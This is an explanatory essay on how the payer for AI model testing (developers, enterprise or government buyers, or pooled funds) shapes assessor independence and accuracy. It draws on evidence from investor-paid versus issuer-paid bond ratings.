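# Testing of AI models paid for by enterprise customers and government buyers

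## Who builds, who buys and who pays for a test

Hospitals, banks, insurers and government departments use AI models that other firms built. Few of them can examine those models from the inside, so they rely on tests and on the people who run them. Assurance is the general term for producing evidence, through testing, audit or certification, about an AI system that someone other than its maker can rely on.

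Most outside testing of the leading models depends on the companies that build them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal by nearly fifty researchers for stricter audits of those companies, describes assessors funded by philanthropy and by the developers. Customers could pay instead. Would that remove the leniency critics expect when a developer pays for its own test? And why do customers who pay for tests look for unreliable answers and legal exposure far more than for catastrophic harm?

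### From model to finished system

Suppose a health insurer wants an assistant on its website that tells members what their policies cover. The developer is the company that trains the underlying model and sells access to it through an API, a connection that lets other software send the model text and receive its replies. The integrator is a software firm that buys this access and builds a product around it. It writes the standing instructions, connects the model to the insurer's policy documents and claims records, adds a filter that blocks certain replies, and perhaps lets the assistant open a claim. The insurer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. One company can hold two of these roles. Developers often deploy their own models, and a large insurer might do the integration in-house.

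A tester can examine either the bare model, without the insurer's documents or the filter, or the finished assistant that members use. The assistant may do better or worse than the model. A model that does well on medical and legal exams will still misinform members if the integrator loaded last year's policy documents. A good filter may also prevent harm from a model that writes abuse on request.

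The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports on a trial that Singapore ran to test finished products. The foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the state's Infocomm Media Development Authority, paired 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. According to the foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable*, the testers examined the real-life application rather than the foundation model. The foundation reasoned that connecting a model to existing data, processes and software creates more places where something can go wrong, and that an error tolerable in a customer-service chatbot may be intolerable in a clinic. It also complained that much current testing looks at the safety of models and neglects the reliability of whole applications. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies together with academics and civil-society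 groups, likewise advises policymakers that assurance matters most at the level of systems.

Brundage and colleagues emphasize auditing developers, because an improvement to one model reaches every product built on it. They also think an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has audited the underlying model. I see no real conflict between the two camps, because the tests measure different things.

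 The insurer's test covers the questions its members ask, and a test of the model covers what the model can do for anyone.

Either kind of result can become outdated. Brundage and colleagues report that developers often change their systems without giving outside assessors early access, and that an audit's conclusion may be misleading within days or weeks. The insurer may not even know that the model behind its assistant has changed. A small project called stampr-AI tries to detect such changes by monitoring APIs for shifts in a model's "fingerprint".

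### The roles in an assessment

The usual description of an assurance engagement comes from accounting and has three parties. *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), from the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), calls them the responsible party, the practitioner and the assurance user. In the example, these are the assistant's supplier, the testing firm and the insurer.

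The scheme leaves out money and power, so one also has to ask who requires the test, who chooses the assessor, who pays, who grants access to the system, who sees the result, and who can act on it. One company may do all six, or several parties may divide them. *Audit Cards* (2025) is a template that covers much of this, with fields for how the auditor was selected, conflicts of interest, compensation, level of access and access to the results. Published work often omits these details. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of integrated AI systems, found no explicit auditor role in over half of the documents it reviewed, and most of the actors it did find were neither external nor independent. About two-thirds of that literature consists of concepts and proposals, though, so the finding describes a young research field better than commercial practice.

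A tester's funding and its access to models can come from different sources. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do unaided, has not accepted funding from AI companies, but it uses large amounts of free tokens (the units of text developers use to measure model usage). Developers could stop providing those tokens, even though they don't pay METR's salaries.

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, studied this kind of dependence in twelve African evaluation projects and in joint tests by government AI institutes. In a 2025 joint exercise on AI agents, led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but no Kenyan team is recorded as running a model. Across the twelve projects, evaluators who designed a test without controlling the computing power,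 funding and model access behind it reached partial independence at most. The sample is small and the coding involves judgement, but the lesson also applies to a customer who writes and pays for a test while the seller controls access to the model.

The parties also differ in what they can do about a test's findings. The insurer can refuse the assistant, switch off a feature or demand a lower price, but only the developer can retrain the model. A testing firm under a non-disclosure agreement may find a serious flaw and be unable to do any of these things or warn anyone else.

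### Three ways to pay

Under seller-pays, the company whose product is being assessed pays the assessor. People who study bond ratings call this issuer-pays. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes an example. OpenAI invites the assessors, gives them early versions of its models, and offers all of them compensation in cash or model credits, which some decline. It reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It also decides whether to release the model.

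In a buyer-pays arrangement, called investor-pays in bond ratings, the customer pays the assessor and receives the findings. For example, an insurer might hire a testing firm to put five hundred old coverage questions to an AI assistant and compare its answers with the decisions of experienced claims staff.

In the remaining arrangement, the buyer makes an assessment a condition of purchase, and the seller chooses and pays the assessor. This is easy to mistake for testing that the buyer pays for. Corporate customers commonly ask a software supplier for a SOC 2 report, which is an outside auditor's opinion on how a service company protects its customers' data, and the supplier pays for it. Some leading AI developers commission such reports.

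| Role | Seller-pays | Buyer-pays | Buyer-required, seller-paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requires the test | Usually the seller, sometimes a regulator | Buyer | Buyer |
| Chooses the assessor | Seller | Buyer | Seller |
| Pays | Seller | Buyer | Seller, who may recover the cost in the price |
| Grants access beyond the ordinary product | Seller | Seller | Seller |
| Sees the full result | Seller | Buyer | Seller, then customers who ask |
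| Can act on it | Seller can repair or withhold the product | Buyer can refuse or restrict it | Both |

The entries describe typical cases, and a contract can change any of them. The access row is the same in every column. A customer can test the ordinary product without permission, but deeper access requires the seller's consent, whoever pays for the test.

### Why critics fear the seller's money

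Seller-pays bias is an assessor's tendency to be lenient toward the company it assesses because that company pays and can take its business elsewhere. It can arise without a bribe, because the seller chooses among several assessors, each of whom knows that a harsh report makes the next contract less likely. Over the years, the assessors that sellers like to hire are the ones that stay in business. OpenAI says it never makes payment contingent on results, and SecureBio, a non-profit that tests whether models could help someone cause biological harm, has the same rule for the funding it accepts. Such a rule stops the crudest form of the bias but does little to reduce the incentive to be lenient in order to win the next contract.

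Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, is the standard warning about auditors' conflicts of interest. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from the company and ignored signs of fraud, as Koivula and Tlaie (2025) describe in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. They think AI assessors face the same pressure because many are small, some of their staff may hold shares in the companies they assess, and an assessor may later want a job there. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's *Fund and Facilitate Growth of the Accountability Ecosystem* (2024) reports that commenters also worried about auditors becoming captured by the companies that hire them. Some doubted that formal rules would help, since an auditor can meet the legal requirements for independence and still depend on the company in practice.

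Much of the case that payers influence AI test results is argued by analogy. Koivula and Tlaie name no AI assessment that was more lenient because of who paid for it. Brundage and colleagues fear that auditing will decline into "rubber stamping", but they acknowledge that evidence on other ways of paying is limited and do not yet recommend any of them. Better evidence comes from fields such as bond rating and pollution control, where researchers have compared findings under different payers.

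Assessors also face pressure that doesn't come from fees. Developers take part in testing voluntarily, so an assessor who wants to see the next model has to stay on good terms with them. Brundage and colleagues think this may lead assessors to avoid findings that put access at risk. Having the buyer pay would not remove that pressure, at least for tests that need the developer's cooperation. Some assessors try to limit it by contract. SecureBio, for example, lets developers mark confidential business information in a draft report but doesn't let them remove unfavourable results.

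Koivula and Tlaie propose that each leading developer pay about 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, roughly $10 million to $50 million, into a common fund that would select and pay the assessors. The developers would still supply most of the money, but they would lose the power to reward a friendly assessor. This suggests that comparisons of testing arrangements should look at who chooses the assessor as closely as at who pays.

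### How buyers get tests done

A buyer can set a purchasing requirement, a condition in a tender or contract that obliges the seller to supply test results or let the buyer run tests. Brundage and colleagues want governments to include audits of leading AI developers in their purchasing requirements, with the strongest conditions for uses such as health and defence. Either the buyer or the seller may pay for the testing. For example, when an insurer buys a model, the seller pays if the contract requires it to produce a certificate, but the insurer pays if the contract lets its own testers examine the model.

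A customer-commissioned audit is ordered and paid for by a deployer and covers a product it uses or is about to use. Demand for outside assurance is currently low. Partnership on AI's *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?* attributes this to an immature market, with unclear expectations from regulators and limited awareness among deployers, and not to indifference to risk among deployers.

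Acquisition testing is testing that a government carries out or pays for to decide what to buy or whether to keep using a product. Governments also test models for other reasons. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, examines new models before release because they might endanger the public, and it would have reason to do so even if no ministry bought them. Public money pays for both kinds of test, but the government acts as a customer only in acquisition testing.

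### What a buyer might be afraid of

Reliability is how consistently a system gives correct and usable results on the buyer's own task. If an insurer's assistant tells one member that their policy covers physiotherapy and another member with the same policy that it does not, the assistant is unreliable, however well its model scores on general exams. The insurer can check for this by asking the assistant a list of questions and having someone who knows the answers review its replies.

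Liability is legal responsibility for harm, in this case harm that follows from what an AI system produced or did. Suppose a health plan member relies on a wrong answer from the insurer's AI assistant, has an operation and then has to pay the whole bill. She may sue the insurer, and a court may ask whether it took reasonable care before deploying the assistant. Brundage and colleagues point out that nobody has settled what reasonable care means for a company deploying such models, so a decision that looked sensible at the time may later count as negligent. A dated test report from an outside firm is useful evidence for the defence. The same error can therefore be a reliability problem when it occurs and a liability problem a year later. A consistent assistant can still create liability, for example by giving every member the same unlawful advice.

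Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large harm, most of it to people outside the transaction, from events such as major cyberattacks, loss of control of a system or AI help with biological weapons. A dangerous-capability test checks whether a model could enable or cause such harm, whatever a given customer uses it for. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI invited a panel of subject-matter experts to try their own biological scenarios on a "helpful-only" model, a version that answers even harmful requests. The experts judged how much its guidance would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice. OpenAI wanted to know whether the system could bring a motivated novice materially closer to carrying out the biological work.

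The insurer's assistant might run on a model from the same family. The insurer's members would never ask it for help planning an attack, the integrator's filter would probably stop them if they did, and the insurer has no access to the helpful-only version. Even if the assistant answered five hundred coverage questions perfectly, the insurer would not learn what the model would do for someone planning an attack.

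## What economic models predict when the buyer pays

If the insurer hires the testing firm, the firm no longer has to please the assistant's supplier. Economists have studied this kind of switch most closely in bond ratings. A rating agency grades how likely a company is to repay its bonds, and investors use the grade to decide which bonds to buy and at what price. Moody's, S&P and Fitch charge the company selling the bonds, known as the issuer, while Egan-Jones, a smaller American agency, charges investors.

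### Why the user's money should help

In this example, which uses invented figures, the supplier is paying an assessor that has found a serious flaw in the insurer's assistant. Another contract from the supplier next year would bring the assessor $200,000 in profit. Reporting the flaw cuts the chance of winning that contract from 80 per cent to 40 per cent, which costs the assessor $80,000 on average. Leaving it out carries a 10 per cent chance that somebody later traces a failure back to the assessor, which would then lose $500,000 of other business, an average cost of $50,000. The assessor is therefore $30,000 better off on average if it leaves the flaw out.

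If the insurer pays instead, the assessor's next contract depends on a company that a wrong answer would hurt. The insurer wants to hear about the flaw, so an honest report no longer endangers that contract. Keeping quiet still costs the assessor $50,000 on average and now gains it nothing, so it has a reason to report the flaw even if it is no more scrupulous than before.

When the buyer pays, the supplier also loses the chance to shop around for the most favourable result. Suppose a supplier that pays for its own tests asks three honest firms how often the assistant gives a wrong answer. The true rate is 6 per cent, and the firms, each using a different sample of questions, measure 4, 6 and 8 percent. If the supplier publishes only the 4 per cent result, the published figure is a third too low, even though every firm reported its result honestly.

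*Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias* models this practice in bond markets and traces the problem to secrecy. If investors know which ratings an issuer has bought, and publishing them costs nothing, the issuer has to publish them all, because investors would assume the worst about any it held back. If investors don't know what the issuer bought, a missing rating may only mean that the issuer never asked for one, so the issuer can hide bad ratings. An insurer that orders its own tests avoids this problem because it knows how many it ordered.

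The same reasoning suggests a cheaper remedy, a public register of every test that a developer commissions. The register would end shopping for favorable reports even if developers kept paying, but it would not change the $80,000 that an honest report costs the assessor.

Honest reporting also doesn't guarantee careful work. Suppose a careful test costs the assessor $60,000 more in staff time than a superficial one, and the insurer can't tell the difference from the report. If the assessor would lose $500,000 when caught skimping, a 10 per cent chance of being caught costs it $50,000 on average, so it skimps whoever is paying. At a 20 per cent chance, the average cost rises to $100,000, and it does the work properly.

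*Who Should Pay for Credit Ratings and How?* (Kashyap and Kovrijnykh, 2016) models a rating agency whose effort nobody outside the agency can observe. Investors use its ratings to decide whether to finance a firm, and the quality of the ratings depends on that effort. The paper works out the best way to pay the agency when the rating is ordered by the firm, by investors, or by a hypothetical planner who weighs the costs and benefits to everyone. Errors are larger when the firm orders the rating than when investors do, which supports buyer-pays. But in both cases errors are larger than the planner would want, and investors order ratings more often than either the firm or the planner would. By analogy, an insurer buying AI tools would get better tests by paying for them itself, but would also pay for some that weren't worth the money, such as a full outside assessment of a tool that only drafts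 internal memos.

An assessor has more reason to fear exposure when its mistakes are easier to see, and bond market prices can reveal a rating agency's mistakes. *Credit Ratings and Market Information* (Piccolo and Shapiro, 2022) models a rating followed by trading in the borrower's credit risk. The better informed the trading, the more clearly the price reveals errors in the rating, which gives the agency more reason to be accurate. In the model, this discipline persists when several agencies compete, but it is specific to the market for credit risk. No traded price falls when an insurer's AI assistant starts misinforming members, so a testing firm's mistake may be known only to the insurer and a few customers.

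### Forty buyers and one test

Suppose a thorough test of one widely used model costs $400,000 and 40 companies are about to adopt the model. Each would gain $30,000 from the result, mostly by avoiding errors. Together they would gain $1.2 million, three times the cost. But a company that paid for the test alone would lose $370,000, so no company does.

The 40 buyers could form a pool to split the $400,000 cost of testing. If all of them join, each pays $10,000 for testing that is worth $30,000 to it, a gain of $20,000. Joining is worthwhile as long as each member's share stays below $30,000, which takes at least 14 members.

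| Members | Each pays | Each member's net gain |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| 20 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| 14 | $28,571 | $1,429 |
| 13 | $30,769 | –$769 |

If everyone can see the result, companies have a reason to leave the pool long before it shrinks to 13. A company that stays out gains $30,000, while a member of the full pool nets only $20,000, and each departure raises the bill for the rest. At 15 members, any one of them could still leave without stopping the test. At 14, a departure would end it, so the members have a small reason to stay. One stable outcome is therefore that 14 companies pay for a test that 40 use. The other is that every company waits to be among the 26 that pay nothing, and nobody commissions the test.

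Hiding the result from non-members helps, but only if they can't infer much of it from what members do. Suppose outsiders see several members stop using the model for claims decisions after reading the report, and this gives them $22,000 of the $30,000 benefit. Joining would then add only $8,000 for a $10,000 fee, so even the full pool of 40 would break up.

Secrecy is also wasteful. According to a column on VoxEU, an economics policy site, only those who pay get the information in a user-pays system, even though sharing it costs almost nothing once it exists. The column adds that users tend not to buy information about new and small firms. A start-up with a better claims assistant and three customers would have this problem, because those customers would gain a total of $90,000 from a $400,000 test.

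A supplier can prevent free-riding by commissioning the test itself and adding $10,000 to each of the 40 bills, so that no company can use the product without contributing. This is an advantage of seller-pays, and any replacement needs another way to collect the money.

In *Ratings Reform* (2011), John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, thinks that a system in which subscribers pay is unlikely to develop without regulation. He therefore considers a modified system for structured finance (bundling loans such as mortgages into securities), meant to keep the advantage and remove the bias. The investor would choose the rating agency, and the issuer or the deal's arranger would pay for the initial rating. Koivula and Tlaie's common fund also separates choice from payment, but there the fund chooses the assessor. If Coffee's system were applied to AI, the developer would pay for a test by a firm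 that its customers had picked. That could work for a product already in use, but before a release nobody knows who the customers will be.

### Accurate raters that still don't win

Free-riding might only slow the spread of buyer-paid ratings, since a more accurate rater could still draw customers from lenient rivals until it dominated the market. *The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies* (Bongaerts, 2019) examines this possibility in a model where investor-paid and issuer-paid agencies compete directly.

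Issuers in the model get private benefits that investors don't share. A manager may enjoy running a bigger company whether or not the loan that paid for its growth was a good one. Issuers therefore want a high grade even for a weak bond, and the agencies they pay inflate their ratings. Investor-paid agencies do best by being more accurate. Their subscribers can pick out the sounder bonds, which leaves everyone else with a worse selection. This adverse selection ought to push the remaining investors to subscribe.

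Even so, Bongaerts finds that investor-paid ratings do not come to dominate. Part of the reason is that the fee is a sunk cost, which an investor cannot recover whatever it does next. Likewise, if the insurer tested four assistants at $50,000 each to buy one, it would have spent $200,000, and the winning supplier would have no reason to deduct that from the price. Issuers and the agencies they pay also respond to the competition. In AI testing, a supplier whose customers had begun to run their own tests might hire a stricter assessor, and the customers would then learn less from their own tests than they had expected. Another reason is that some investors free-ride on those who subscribe.

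The model also predicts that investor-paid ratings reduce welfare, the total benefit to everyone after costs, because they duplicate information. One investor may profit from knowing more than another, but the market as a whole pays twice for much the same information. In an earlier paper, Bongaerts identified three sources of free-riding and concluded that investor-paid agencies are generally not viable in competition with issuer-paid ones.

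How much of this applies to AI depends on what the buyer's test measures. Two ratings of the same bond are redundant because both estimate the risk that the borrower won't repay. But an insurer that tests an assistant on its own policy documents learns something it could not have learned from a developer's test. The criticism that duplicate tests are wasteful applies better to generic questions. If 40 companies each pay to find out how often the same model invents a legal citation, 39 of the payments are mostly wasted, except as a check on the first result.

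In both Bongaerts's model and Kashyap and Kovrijnykh's, the buyer's money improves accuracy but also pays for information that isn't worth its cost to society. Buyers may order too much testing when they can learn the answer only by paying. In the free-riding example they order too few tests, because a company that expects to see somebody else's report may order none.

### Buyers who want good news

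The models so far assume that the buyer wants the truth. In *A Recipe for Ratings Reform*, the economist Charles Calomiris (2009) disputes this for bonds. He thinks the pressure to inflate ratings came from investors themselves, who used high ratings to soften the effect of regulation and other limits on what they could hold.

Capital rules give American insurers a reason to want lenient ratings, as *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) explains. For every $100 million of bonds in the lowest investment-grade band, an insurer must hold $1.3 million of capital. In the next band down, it must hold $4.6 million. An insurer that wants the higher interest on a doubtful bond therefore has good reason to favour an agency that rates it investment grade, and an agency that insurers pay has good reason to give that rating. Fazeli describes this as a conflict with the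 regulator, rather than with investors or issuers, and reports some evidence of it at Egan-Jones.

Coffee reviewed the research on how ratings became inflated and, unlike Calomiris, sided with those who blame payments from issuers. Both pressures could operate at once, but they have different remedies. If Calomiris is right, changing who pays would leave the main cause in place, and the rules that reward high ratings would have to change.

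AI has few rules of that kind, so a closer parallel is the market for corporate governance ratings, which Calomiris and Mason (2010) discuss in *Conflicts of Interest, Low-Quality Ratings, and Meaningful Reform*. These ratings grade how well a company's board and rules protect its shareholders. Pension funds and other institutional investors buy them even though they have no formal regulatory role. Calomiris and Mason argue that this is because the funds invest other people's money. A rating helps a fund show a court that it followed a proper process, and helps it defend itself when clients complain about poor returns. For either purpose, a dominant, long-established agency is more useful than an accurate newcomer.

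As evidence that the ratings are poor, Calomiris and Mason cite a 2008 comparison by Daines, Gow and Larcker of four commercial ratings. With one possible exception, the ratings had little or no success in predicting company performance, and they hardly correlated with one another. Calomiris and Mason infer the buyers' motive, however, and present their account as a new interpretation of the industry. Bad ratings could also survive because governance is hard to score.

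Something similar could easily happen inside the insurer. Suppose the claims director signed a three-year, $6 million contract for the assistant in January and promised the board shorter waiting times. In September the board asks for an independent assessment, and the director arranges it. The insurer is paying, so this counts as buyer-pays, but the director needs a clean report to justify the purchase. He picks the testing firm and has it examine routine coverage questions but not appeals. The firm knows he will choose next year's assessor, so he has the same influence over it that the supplier had when the supplier was paying.

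The insurer can reduce this problem by testing before it signs, or by letting its internal auditors choose the assessor. The bias can also run the other way, since a company that regrets its contract may want a damning report to get out of the deal or demand a discount.

Calomiris and Mason distinguish inflated ratings from low-quality ones. If the rating method is sound, investors can correct for inflation by marking every grade down, but they can't correct for a method that measures the wrong thing. Similarly, an experienced reader could discount a testing firm's habit of rounding up, but nobody could work out from the director's report how the assistant handles appeals.

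Their larger claim is that if the people relying on ratings cared about quality, they would refuse debt with unreliable ratings or pay less for it, and sellers would then choose good agencies even while paying the bill. Customers who demand good tests can therefore get them even when the seller pays. If customers only want a certificate on file, they will get poor tests even when they pay for the tests themselves.

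### Where AI differs from bonds

A bond keeps its terms until it matures, but a developer can replace a model at any time, which can make a test result worth less. Suppose the $30,000 was each company's gain from a year's use, and the developer replaces the model after four months. The test is then worth $10,000 to each company, so the full pool of 40 only breaks even and would lose money if one company left. If the model changes every month, a result is worth only $100,000 to all 40 companies together, and a $400,000 test is a bad purchase even without free-riding. Testing each new model could still be worthwhile if most of the first bill goes on designing the questions, because later runs would cost less. If each of the 11 later runs costs $20,000, a year of testing costs $620,000 and the pool needs 21 members instead of 14.

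It is also harder to limit the benefits to the pool's paying members with AI testing than with credit ratings. A rating agency doesn't repair a borrower's finances by downgrading it, but testers who find a flaw in a model would naturally tell the developer, and if the developer fixes it, companies that never paid get the improvement too. The members could keep the flaw to themselves, but then they would go on using a faulty product. In one way AI findings are easier to keep private, because no public market price reveals them, as a bond's price can.

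The adverse selection in Bongaerts's model is also weaker for AI assistants. Investors with better information buy the sound bonds and leave the rest to others, but one insurer's purchase of a good assistant doesn't stop others from buying it. Companies therefore lose less by skipping testing and feel less pressure to pay for it. They might still suffer if suppliers saved their most careful work for customers who test.

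The example also assumed that 40 companies want the same question answered. A bank and a hospital may both want to know whether a model leaks records, but only the hospital needs to know whether it reads a drug chart correctly, so the part of the test they would pay for together may be small. The $30,000 counts only what each company would gain, so it leaves out harm to outsiders.

A buyer's threat to switch assessors works only if others are available. Singapore found 16 specialist firms for its trial of finished applications, which suggests that an insurer testing its own assistant would have some choice. For tests that need deeper access to the underlying model, the insurer can choose only among assessors that the developer admits. Many assessors may also work for both developers and buyers. A firm that earned $2 million a year from developers and $50,000 from the insurer would have to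 consider how the developers would react to its report, even though the insurer paid for it.

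## Bond ratings paid for by investors and by issuers

Bond ratings are a good way to check these predictions because borrowers eventually repay their bonds or default. S&P's grades run from AAA, for the safest borrowers, to D, for those that have defaulted, and plus and minus signs mark smaller steps called notches. Bonds graded BBB- or better are investment grade, and the rest are high-yield. Investors want more interest from borrowers with weak grades because the risk is higher. A bond's spread is its extra yield over a US Treasury bond of the same maturity, measured in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point.

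### S&P changes its payer in 1974

The large agencies used to sell their ratings to investors. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) used the gap between the two dates to study the effect of the change. It compared the grades that the two agencies gave the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

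While only Moody's charged issuers, its grades were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging issuers, its grades rose until the difference disappeared. Moody's charged issuers throughout the period, so it serves as a benchmark. A stronger economy, for example, would have raised both agencies' grades and left the gap unchanged.

S&P's ratings rose by about 20 per cent of a rating category on average, which cut the spread by roughly 10 basis points. That saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974, or more than $222,000 in 2010 money. S&P raised its ratings only where the conflict of interest was greater, which Jiang and colleagues measured by higher expected fees or lower credit quality. If S&P had relaxed its standards generally, the other bonds' ratings should have risen too.

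*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) agrees that ratings rose after agencies switched to charging issuers, but argues that they didn't get worse. An agency under contract to a company can learn things the company doesn't publish. After the switch, more optimistic ratings from issuer-paid agencies predicted higher profits, and these agencies became more accurate and timely at predicting default than investor-paid ones.

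Better information would normally lower some grades and raise others. It could still raise the average if S&P had been marking companies down for lack of information, and weaker companies would then gain most because there is more to find out about them. The link with fees is harder to explain this way, unless S&P also examined its bigger customers more closely. The two studies therefore do not show how much of the rise was due to leniency.

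### Where the agencies disagree

*Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2013) compares Moody's, which issuers pay, with Rapid Ratings, which subscribers pay. Moody's ratings were more stable but slower to identify default risk, and they still lagged after the study controlled for Moody's possible aversion to frequent changes. Rapid Ratings also had better accuracy ratios, which measure how well an agency's ranking places the companies that later default near the bottom.

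Strobl and Xia compared ratings from the issuer-paid S&P and the investor-paid Egan-Jones. *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice* (Badoer, Demiroglu and James, 2019) reports that they concluded issuer payment inflates corporate ratings. A gap between two agencies' ratings doesn't prove inflation, because the agencies may use different methods. Badoer and colleagues, who compared the same two agencies, therefore looked for patterns that a difference in method would not produce.

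Among companies with the same S&P grade, those that S&P rated higher than Egan-Jones did were riskier and defaulted more often. Companies that Egan-Jones rated higher than S&P did had about the same default rate as companies on which the agencies agreed. If the disagreements had been honest differences of opinion, the companies Egan-Jones rated higher should have defaulted less often. S&P was also more likely to give the higher grade when the issuer brought it more revenue or was near the line between investment grade and high-yield.

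The most persuasive test used mergers and closures of brokerage firms, which left some companies with fewer analysts forecasting their earnings and outsiders less able to notice a flattering rating. S&P then became more likely to rate those companies higher than Egan-Jones did, compared with companies that had the same pair of grades and had lost no analysts. Changes in credit quality are an unlikely explanation, because a merger between brokers gives no information about a borrower's finances. The result was also unfavorable to S&P, which had previously paid James as an expert in litigation.

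Investors partly saw through S&P's higher ratings. They demanded higher yields on bonds that S&P rated higher than Egan-Jones did, and some companies with favourable S&P ratings borrowed from better-informed lenders instead of selling bonds.

### The race to downgrade

A downgrade is of little use to investors who already know about the problem. Berwart, Guidolin and Milidonis (2013) note in *An Empirical Analysis of Changes in the Relative Timeliness* that the large agencies still rated Enron and WorldCom investment grade only days before the companies filed for bankruptcy. They examined rating changes by Egan-Jones, Moody's, S&P and Fitch from July 1997 to December 2007 to test whether one agency's past changes help predict another's later ones. If Egan-Jones's downgrades help predict Moody's but not the other way round, Egan-Jones is leading.

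Earlier studies, the best known of which used data ending in 2002, found this one-way lead. In the longer sample, the influence ran both ways. A downgrade by Egan-Jones made downgrades by the others more likely for up to six months, and a downgrade by one of the others made an Egan-Jones downgrade more likely for up to four months. Egan-Jones still tended to move first on upgrades.

Issuers paid the three large agencies throughout, so a change of payer can't explain why the agencies caught up. The researchers also estimated from the data when the relationship between each pair of agencies had changed. The dates differed, but all came after the tightening of American regulation that followed the 2002 hearings. The researchers concluded that tighter rules had threatened the large agencies' market power and given them a reason to improve. They also describe a study by Cheng and Neamtiu, which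 likewise found that after 2002 the large agencies downgraded defaulting bonds earlier.

Share prices fell further after Egan-Jones's downgrades than after the others', which suggests that investors considered its downgrades more informative. The published version (Berwart and colleagues, 2019) adds data from after December 2007, when Egan-Jones became a Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organization. Registration lets regulators and regulated companies use an agency's grades in official rules. Some of the differences in speed and market impact had faded in that later period.

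Egan-Jones's registration let Bruno, Cornaggia and Cornaggia separate the effect of who pays from the effect of regulatory status. If official status made agencies slow to change their ratings, Egan-Jones should have become more like Moody's after 2007. In their data it stayed faster than Moody's, which favours the view that who pays affects an agency's speed.

Competition from Egan-Jones may also have improved its rivals' work. A summary by the CFA Institute (2014) reports that S&P's ratings became three times as responsive to changes in credit risk after Egan-Jones began covering a company. The earlier arrival of Fitch, which issuers also pay, had made the established agencies' ratings less informative and more favorable to issuers. According to *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure*, company managers volunteered more bad news once Egan-Jones covered their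 company, but not once S&P did.

These two results may partly reflect timing. Egan-Jones rates bonds when its clients ask, and clients might ask when they begin to worry. A company getting into trouble has more bad news to disclose, which gives S&P more to respond to.

### Two issuer-paid agencies, two results

Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, compared Egan-Jones, which investors pay, with each of the three large agencies separately. They found that neither investor-paid nor issuer-paid ratings were stricter or more accurate overall. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones. Fitch was more lenient than Egan-Jones, and its accuracy was similar or lower. Issuers pay both S&P and Fitch, so who pays cannot account for the difference between them.

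Klement's *Are issuer paid ratings really better* describes a comparison of how well S&P and Egan-Jones predicted defaults over one and three years. An agency can catch more defaults by giving every issuer a low grade, so the comparison also counts false alarms. At the same rate of false alarms, S&P warned of more defaults than Egan-Jones.

Egan-Jones also changed its grades more often than the issuer-paid agencies and made fewer downgrades of several notches at once, but it was more likely to reverse a change. Qin and Zhou found that markets reacted more strongly to the issuer-paid agencies' changes, whereas Berwart and colleagues had found a stronger reaction to Egan-Jones's downgrades in the years to 2007. The findings may differ because Egan-Jones's advantage faded, as Berwart and colleagues' later data suggest, or because the two studies measured the reaction differently.

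S&P can be more accurate than Egan-Jones overall and still inflate some grades. Suppose S&P rates 1,000 companies, 950 of them very accurately, but inflates the grades of 50 good customers. Egan-Jones, with less information, could rank the 1,000 less accurately and still spot many of the 50 inflated grades. Qin and Zhou measured overall accuracy, while Badoer and colleagues looked at the companies on which the agencies disagreed. On this evidence, an insurer choosing one agency would prefer S&P, but one that already used S&P would still learn something from Egan-Jones.

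### When investors want a high grade

Fazeli tested whether insurers' wish for lower capital charges leads Egan-Jones to inflate its grades. He studied ratings of bonds from US public companies from the third quarter of 2013 to the third quarter of 2015. He sorted the bonds in each capital band into quartiles by spread and controlled for each bond's terms and the company's size, debts and profits.

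A wide spread usually means that investors see more risk, so an agency should not favour such bonds. Among 768 observations in the three safest bands, however, the coefficient in Fazeli's model implies that the quarter with the widest spreads had about 2.8 times the odds of a better band from Egan-Jones as the quarter with the narrowest. He found no such pattern at Moody's. According to his Oxford Law Blogs summary, *Conflict of Interest in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (2022), the difference between the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds was greater where a better grade could move a bond into a band with a lower capital charge.

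A single generous agency can reduce the capital an insurer must hold against a bond, because insurance regulators use the lower of two ratings but the second lowest of three or more. Suppose Moody's rates a bond just above the investment-grade line and S&P rates it just below. An insurer with $100 million of that bond must hold $4.6 million of capital against it. If Egan-Jones then adds an investment-grade rating, the second lowest of the three is investment grade and the insurer needs only $1.3 million.

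Fazeli infers the motive from the pattern of grades because his data don't include conversations between Egan-Jones and its clients. Egan-Jones works from public information while Moody's can see private documents, so he limited the study to public companies to reduce that difference. His estimates for riskier bonds are based on only 31 issuers.

In an experiment described in *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), Tang, Peytcheva and Li tested whether a client's investment position biases credit ratings. Graduate business students played rating analysts and received a credit model's output for two companies. Some learned that an important client had a long position and would profit if the company did well, and others that the client had a short position and would profit if it did badly. Students gave higher ratings when the client was long and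 lower ratings when it was short. The bias was smaller when the company's other investors were sophisticated.

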